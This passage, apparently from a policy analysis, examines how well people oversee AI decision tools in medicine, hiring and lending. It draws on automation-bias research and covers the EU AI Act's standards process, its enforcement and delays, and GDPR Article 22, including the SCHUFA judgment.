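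These clinicians worked in good conditions. The researchers told them how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its mistakes, displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis and warned them not to rely on it completely. No patient's treatment depended on their answers. Even so, all the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for a law that requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, because people can know about the bias in general without noticing it in themselves.

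*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that people can often follow wrong suggestions from a system they have come to trust, but its figures are poor estimates for a working clinic because a system that makes no mistakes at first and then fails on 30% of cases is unusual.

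Overseers can also judge a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation with trainee radiologists. When the AI estimate was wrong, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. A recruiter could likewise write "strong candidate" in the notes and then reject the applicant because of a low score.

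### Recruiters and lenders choosing applicants

Hiring is harder to study than medicine, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by creating small jobs and loans of their own. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

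In 2023 researchers asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The last third had a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

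The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the preference for Germans, while the generic AI turned the preference for women into one for men. In a summary published by the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

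Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants chose the applicant with a clearly better AI grade only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They ignored much of its useful advice but still adopted some of its discrimination. A warning against trusting the score too much would have addressed only the discrimination, and might have led participants to ignore even more of the useful advice.

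The experiment is a hard test of oversight for two reasons. The payments rewarded picking good performers, whether or not the choice was fair, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two (91.3% against 84.5% in the hiring task). The professionals also saw only the characteristics the AI had already used, so they had little to add, whereas a real recruiter can read the whole CV or telephone the applicant. But the payments resembled real work in one respect, because 13 participants said in follow-up interviews that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

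### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as inviting or rejecting a job applicant.

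The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

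Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (0.35). The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks, so some individual entries may be wrong.

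The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation would do without the oversight rule. If the bank would otherwise have recruiters read every CV unaided, the gain over people alone is what matters, and giving recruiters the tool looks like a good idea. If the bank would otherwise let the tool decide, recruiters have to do better than the tool alone, and on average people in these experiments did not.

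The knee study is an exception, since the AI was better than the average clinician and the combination still beat both. The most likely reason is that the AI and the clinicians tended to fail on different scans. The fake-review readers had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against. Before buying a tool, an employer could test whether its recruiters would catch the tool's errors by having them judge a set of CVs unaided and counting how many of those errors they would have avoided.

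Most of this research still does not closely resemble real oversight work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks. A participant who checks scans for an afternoon does not face a manager's targets or the boredom of doing the same work for months.

### Interfaces, workload and training

The usual reply to Green is that bad design causes these failures. Green accepts that some improvement is possible, but several popular remedies have worked less well than hoped.

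Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study of hospital clinicians from 13 US states, in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy and common image-based explanations did not offset the harm. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation. These findings are compatible because an explanation can persuade people to accept advice that is usually good without helping them reject bad advice.

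Clearer displays have also had limited benefits for people overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so a log of their clicks and opened files would have made them look diligent, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

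Changing when people see the AI's advice seems more promising. Green mentions experiments in which people made better decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the algorithm's. Another option is to hide the advice when it is likely to be bad. The researchers in the knee study identified a range of AI outputs more likely to mislead a clinician than to help. Using their existing readings rather than a new trial, they estimated that withholding these outputs would cut automation bias by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also report that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. For the CV-screening tool, this would mean showing no score for an unusual CV and leaving the recruiter to read it.

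Organisations can also give people and AI different jobs. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where the two handled separate parts of a task, but it could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents caught only 12% of the errors introduced by the agents under the team leader in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. But the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. That check can be useful even with a low catch rate if it finds errors that would otherwise be missed.

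Workload also matters, though the evidence is less exact. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* summarises medical research that found automation bias was more likely with high workload, complex tasks and time pressure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses, but the team did not measure whether this caught more errors.

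The bank can't derive a maximum number of CVs per hour from any of this. Speed alone is also a weak sign of carelessness. With AI help, the most expert group in the knee study took 8.4 seconds per scan and was right 98.2% of the time. But they were answering one narrow question about an image, while a recruiter has to read a career history.

Green cites research in which training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Experience does not eliminate it either, since even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Adding feedback may be more useful, because recruiters who never learn how their overrides turned out cannot tell which were good.

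### Testing the overseers

A bank that plants errors to test its recruiters, as in AESIA's "forced error" mode, also needs to include correct outputs. Otherwise, a recruiter who overrules everything would get a perfect score. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a similar mix. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and the software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

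A test of that size is easy to run but gives imprecise answers about an individual. If a recruiter catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The rate of wrongly overturned cases is even harder to measure. In the invented example, the difference between 1% and 3% decided whether review was worthwhile, but in a test with 100 correct outputs, that is only one mistake versus three. An employer would need to combine many recruiters' results or test for months. These experiments did not address whether planted errors also keep people alert.

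While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. Green would go further. Before using an algorithm in an important decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and publish both for public review and approval. An agency without this evidence could not go ahead by promising to keep a person involved. This process would suit a public benefits office better than a private employer, which has no public to ask for approval, but the law could still require an employer to produce the evidence.

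Green calls this institutional oversight, and it does not have to replace human oversight of individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately than others'. A recruiter can ignore the AI's assessment of one applicant. A second group monitors the whole system and can switch the assessment off, and a third checks compliance and proposes fixes for unfairness. The recruiter could easily miss the difference in accuracy because it only becomes visible across many applicants.

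### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Some defend human oversight on grounds other than error rates. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. On this view, an applicant is owed consideration by a person who can understand unusual circumstances and answer for the decision. Green agrees that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement.

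This is a good reply for some decisions, but its defenders should acknowledge that human review can lead to more wrong decisions. In the invented example with 585 errors, 85 more people received a wrong decision than would have without review. The reply also works only if the reviewer actually considers the case. An applicant gains no dignity from a recruiter who clicks "reject" without reading the application, and would probably feel worse on learning of it.

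The argument is stronger for reviews that people request after a decision. People who complain are probably more likely than others to have suffered an error, and they can supply facts the system never had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 rejected applicants ask for a review and that 30% of their rejections were wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct rejections leave 180 errors and add 21, so the total falls from 300 to 201. Reviewers with the same abilities made the results worse when they checked all 10,000 applications. But these reviews help only people who are able to request them and, as Green points out, the harm may be done before anyone looks at the case.

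## Who sets the EU's standards for oversight and who enforces them

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it does not say, for example, how many of a CV-screening tool's bad scores a recruiter must catch. Two private standards bodies are writing the details. The company that makes the tool will then usually check it itself, and a national authority may examine it once it is on the market.

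### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission requests these standards from one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request for AI standards in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and issued an amended request in 2025. The request covers quality management, conformity assessment and the requirements in Articles 10 to 15 of the Act, which include human oversight.

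JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. Anyone may comment on a finished draft through the national standards institutes, such as Germany's DIN, which then vote on it. If they approve it, the Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the AI Act and the Commission's standardisation request, then decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

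The standard gains legal effect only when it is published in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it then benefits from a presumption of conformity, so an authority inspecting the CV-screening tool would have to start by assuming that the tool meets Article 14, as far as the standard covers that article. The software company could prove compliance another way, but it would have to persuade the authority without the presumption, and few companies will want to. Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can demand changes even to a compliant system if it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a published standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its reference in the Official Journal.

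The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Requirements must also concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits lifts better than human oversight, because it keeps recruiters' workload and training out of the standard. The standard could require a screen that hides a candidate's score until the recruiter has recorded a view, but it could not require a company to employ enough recruiters to read the CVs.

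The Commission appears to take the assessment seriously. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, because it rests on a different concept of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk generally refers to uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it refers to harm to people.

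### The draft standard on human oversight

JTC 21 originally put human oversight in the same draft European standard as logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, recorded the end of a comment period on it in November 2024, and AESIA still referred to it in its oversight guide of December 2025. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the committee has moved human oversight to Part 3, prEN 18229-3.

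BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of the Part 3 draft, dated 30 July 2026. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed on 7 August and was open for comment until 7 October. JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments, the national institutes to vote, and the Commission to make its assessment. Until then, following the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

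According to the table of contents published by DIN, the committee's draft starts with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", and then sorts oversight measures into three categories: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. If the bank's rejections go out every evening, the reaction timeframe is a few hours, so a monthly review of the logs would come too late for the applicant. A provider that had to work out this timeframe first would find it harder to present the monthly review as sufficient. Other clauses deal with overload, with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and with cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. There are also separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on bringing the system to a safe state.

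The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause is promising because it goes beyond the printed warning that Laux and Ruschemeier feared. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, while the rules for remote biometric identification take up about two. Those rules include a clause on the competence of the people who verify matches, which may fit poorly with the Commission's preference for requirements about the product.

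A test for automation bias needs a pass mark. Without one, a provider could find that recruiters followed most of the tool's bad scores and do no more than record this in the technical documentation and add a paragraph to the manual. Setting a pass mark requires more than technical judgement, because someone has to weigh the errors that recruiters miss against the correct results that they overturn. The consumer organisation BEUC objects to leaving such decisions to standards bodies. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it acknowledges that the European system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades, but considers it ill-equipped for the risks that AI poses to consumers.

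### Who checks the product before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must ensure that it passes a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. "Notified bodies" are outside organisations that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring and the other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider |
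| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | The outside body that already assesses the product under its own safety law |

For biometric systems that police, migration or asylum authorities will use, the national market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

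The software company therefore assesses its own CV-screening tool. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares the technical documentation with the requirements (including Article 14), and confirms that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool in the EU database. It has to repeat the assessment if it later modifies the tool substantially. No outsider has to see the results of an automation bias test before the bank starts using the tool.

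The Act's preamble defends self-assessment by arguing that certifiers have experience in product safety but less with the other risks AI poses, and it limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This argument was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had a method for certifying that recruiters can oversee software. It will be weaker once a standard with reproducible tests exists, because a notified body could run those tests as well as the provider. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment for the other listed uses later.

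Finishing the harmonised standards may reduce independent checking of face-recognition systems before sale. Without these standards, a provider must have an outside body assess its system, but once they exist, a provider that follows them can do the assessment itself.

In either case, the assessment covers the provider's product. The bank needs no approval for its own arrangements, such as how many recruiters it assigns to the tool or whether they may overrule it.

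### The complaint about the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the AI standards process was closed and "dominated by a few large companies". The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). In her opening letter, she asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025).

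The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards to people who asked for them. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers. It made four demands:

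- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who write the standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should be able to read minutes and working documents.
- The Commission should further improve the balance of interests represented.

It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21. The European Commission told the Ombudswoman that it holds no official statistics. Commission officials can see on the committee's online platform which national institute appointed an expert, but not whom the expert works for. The code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC present at the start of each meeting forbids participants from revealing who said what, including a speaker's affiliation, without consent.

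The Commission's best evidence against industry dominance is a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This evidence is not very convincing, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the figure groups "independents" with civil society organisations and public authorities. If some of those independents are consultants paid by technology companies, the figure does not show what the complainant wanted to know. A count of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

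Some groups other than large companies also hold positions in the committee. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, including the one drafting the human oversight standard, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. The EU funds part of this work through grants that cover standards in all industries, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

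Seven Commission officials take part as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text and cannot vote. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law.

The Commission rejected most of the complainant's demands. It argued that drafts have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not apply to them or to agendas and minutes. It also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. DIN charges from €105.20 for the human oversight draft. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not fully persuaded. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency,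 inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission is right that a draft standard binds nobody, but the European Parliament debates bills in public even though they don't bind anyone either. The committee will have decided how to test for automation bias by the time the Commission publishes a reference to the human oversight standard, so anyone who first reads the standard then can only object to a finished text. The public comment period partly solves this problem, because anyone can respond before the vote. Commenters can see what the committee proposes, but not which alternatives it rejected or who opposed them.

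The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to standards committees would exclude AI providers and deprive the committees of technical expertise, which is a good argument against copying the rules in full. But the demand for disclosure could still be met, since a company's engineer can say which company pays them and still help write a standard.

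The inquiry ended with a decision on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of standards was substantive, and it was working to involve civil society more. She still made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The Ombudsman highlighted this request in the title of a news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

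An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, but the Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies. It helps fund them, and its current request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society. A future request could also ask for published minutes. CEN and CENELEC might refuse, however, and the Commission would find it hard to insist while it urgently needs their standards.

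### Why the rules start later than planned

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. When it replied to the Ombudswoman in February 2026, the Commission was openly concerned about the delay in the standards and was considering guidance to fill the gap. Article 41 of the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" in place of missing or deficient standards, but it had no plans to do so.

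The European Commission had already proposed delaying the rules in November 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to simplify the Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. The rules would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the member states made those final dates the fixed start dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as CV screening, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

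The main argument for delay is that companies should not have to design for a requirement before anyone has explained how to meet it. If the software company had built its oversight screen in early 2026, it might have had to rebuild the screen when the standard appeared. A large provider can afford to build it twice and pay lawyers in the meantime, but a small one may not be able to. Without the standard, authorities and courts would also have had to decide case by case what "effectively" means, and they could have reached different answers in different countries.

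Opponents of the delay argue that harmonised standards are voluntary and that Articles 14 and 26 are clear enough on the basics. A company, they say, does not need a standard to know that recruiters must be able to overrule a score. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, expressed concern about the delay. Civil society groups objected that people would go without protection while the systems were in use.

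The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The sixteen-month delay therefore allows more CV-screening tools onto the market that may never have to comply in their current form. Software changes often, so many of these tools will probably lose the exemption eventually, but their providers will have a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

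Fixed dates are better than the Commission's original idea of making the starting date depend on when the standards were finished. Companies that must obey the rules also help write the standards, so slow work in the committee could have postponed their own obligations. The committee and the Commission now have nearly 14 months between the end of the German comment period and the start of the rules for hiring tools. That may be enough, but almost two years passed between the comment period on the older document in November 2024 and the one on Part 3.

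The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they had themselves assessed as exempt from the high-risk class. The two data protection bodies opposed this, and the requirement remained. An authority can therefore search the register for recruitment tools whose providers say they are not high-risk, and question doubtful exemptions for tools it would otherwise be unlikely to know about.

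The Commission also proposed replacing the general duty of AI literacy, which requires providers and deployers to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Governments and the Commission would instead encourage companies to do this. The data protection bodies argued that encouragement should supplement the companies' duty, not replace it. The change would matter fairly little for the recruiters in the example, because Article 26 already requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. It would matter more for tools outside the high-risk class, including exempted ones, which have no such requirement.

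### The national authorities

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, while the Commission's AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models. The national authorities come from product safety, where inspectors test products such as toys for choking hazards. Under the Act, they can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, its source code. They can order a company to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. They can also examine a system that its provider classified as exempt from the high-risk rules, and treat it as high-risk if that classification was wrong.

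Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed that deadline. Spain acted early and created a specialised agency, AESIA. The Act also requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Such people are expensive to hire and in demand elsewhere. The postponement gives governments more time to hire them but also reduces the pressure to do so.

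Which authority is responsible depends on how the system is used. Data protection authorities will normally supervise systems used in policing, migration and the courts. A bank's financial supervisor is responsible for AI systems directly connected with the bank's financial services. This would cover software that scores borrowers but not software that screens job applicants, which would fall to the general authority, so two authorities could supervise the same bank. If the bank relied on financial governance rules to meet its monitoring duty for the hiring software, the general authority would have to judge compliance with rules that the financial supervisor knows better.

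Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have a supporting role. Under Article 77, they can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether rights were breached, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. An equality body that suspected that the CV-screening tool scored older women too low could have it tested, which most applicants and their lawyers could not arrange. The tests would reveal biased scores, but not necessarily whether the bank's recruiters ever corrected them.

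### Complaints and fines

Anyone who has grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant need not be a victim, so a trade union or a campaign group could complain about the bank's tool. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision, a new review of the application or compensation.

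Rejected applicants will rarely know enough to complain about oversight, because the notice and explanation the bank must give them would not reveal that a recruiter approved 400 rejections in an hour. The recruiter knows, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but a deployer must keep the logs it controls for only six months unless another law requires longer. Those logs contain the time stamps that would expose careless approval, and the bank could lawfully have deleted them by the time someone complained seven months later.

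Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99, which sets the fines, does not list Article 14, but it covers the provider's general duty to make its system meet the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small software company with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The lower limit is fair to small companies, but a small provider may supply hundreds of employers, and its design mistakes then affect applicants at all of them.

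These are maximum amounts, and authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted intentionally. Each member state decides whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries, a city council that assigned nobody to oversee its hiring software might therefore be ordered to fix this but not fined.

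The EU's maximum fines are far above New York City's limit of $547,500 a year, and a large employer could not treat them as a minor business expense. But a fine is not certain, because an authority must first learn of the problem, obtain the logs in time and show that oversight was not effective. The published standard will affect how hard that is to show. If the standard includes a test with a clear pass mark, the authority can repeat the test. If it mainly requires documents, a provider with complete documents will be difficult to fine, however badly recruiters perform with its tool.

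### Designing for distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) proposes a way to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and divided powers all assume that officials may be incompetent or dishonest, and these checks make it more reasonable for citizens to trust a government.

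Laux derives six principles from this: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. At the bank, recruiters might have to give reasons when they approve a score as well as when they overrule it. They might oversee the tool for a fixed term, so that someone new regularly takes over, and decide borderline cases in pairs. A different department could examine their record, and applicants could challenge the outcome.

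Laux's principles for the people who oversee AI systems are also useful for judging the bodies that set and enforce the rules. Those bodies divide power well. CEN and CENELEC write the standards, and the Commission, which cannot write the text itself, can deny them legal force by refusing to publish a reference to them. National institutes vote collectively, and Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. A court can also interpret the standards, because the Court of Justice is willing to treat them as law.

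They do worse on transparency, since outsiders cannot see who argued for a weak test of automation bias or on whose behalf. They also do worse on justification, because the committee does not have to explain publicly why it chose one requirement over another. An expert from a company that sells hiring software may well have given honest technical advice, but Laux's approach would not require the public to trust that the advice was honest.

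Self-assessment fits the principles least. The software company designs the oversight features, decides whether they work and signs the declaration, and it loses sales if it decides they don't work. A market surveillance authority can make up for some of this after the tool is on sale, if it does not accept the company's file without checking it. It could ask for the raw results of the automation bias test and repeat the test with recruiters from a bank that uses the tool, at their normal workload.

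## The GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions and the Uber fine

Hiring tools do not have to meet the AI Act's oversight rules until December 2027, but the GDPR has restricted solely automated decisions in the EU since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a simple spreadsheet rule as much as to AI, because it depends on what happens to a person. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes Article 22 as a once dormant provision that authorities now actively enforce. The largest case so far is the Dutch fine of nearly €825 million against Uber.

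### How Article 22 works

Suppose the bank sets its CV-screening tool to reject everyone who scores below 60, and no recruiter looks at those applications. Article 22 restricts this practice if the bank is making a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A rejection is clearly a decision about the applicant. It is also solely automated, since nobody at the bank considered the case. Adding a recruiter for a token review would not change this. A company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", according to the guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP, is the Dutch data protection authority.)

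A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example when software cancels a contract or stops a welfare payment. Losing the chance of a job doesn't change the applicant's legal rights but can matter just as much to them, so it counts as similarly significant. Choosing which advertisement to show someone is usually not significant enough to count.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In their guidelines, the authorities treat the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything (Zwenne 2022, lecture slides), although its wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, could suggest that applicants have to object first. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view as the authorities in 2023.

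There are three exceptions, which the law firm Hogan Lovells also lists in a commentary on Dutch guidance:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically sift them without software.
- EU or national law permits the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
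- The person has given explicit consent. Job applicants can rarely do this validly, because consent must be free and few people would dare to refuse a possible employer.

An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that permits such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

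Human involvement can therefore take a case outside Article 22 or, after a lawful automated decision, serve as a remedy for those who ask for it. A bank with 30,000 applicants might lawfully let the tool reject most of them, as long as a person reconsiders the cases of those who object. A bank with only 80 applicants would struggle to show that it needed the tool to decide.

### When a score is already a decision

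The first condition, that there must be a decision, looked easy to avoid. A company that only calculates scores could say that its customers decide, and its customers could say that they only received a score. The Court of Justice addressed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

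The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the person could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

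The judgment makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the decision. A credit score can now fall under the article even though a loan officer signs every refusal, if the officer nearly always follows the score. The same reasoning plausibly covers the CV-screening tool when recruiters reject almost everyone with a low score. It is less clear who would be responsible. SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, whereas a software company often processes CVs on an employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

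The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with a tool does not by itself prove blind reliance on it.

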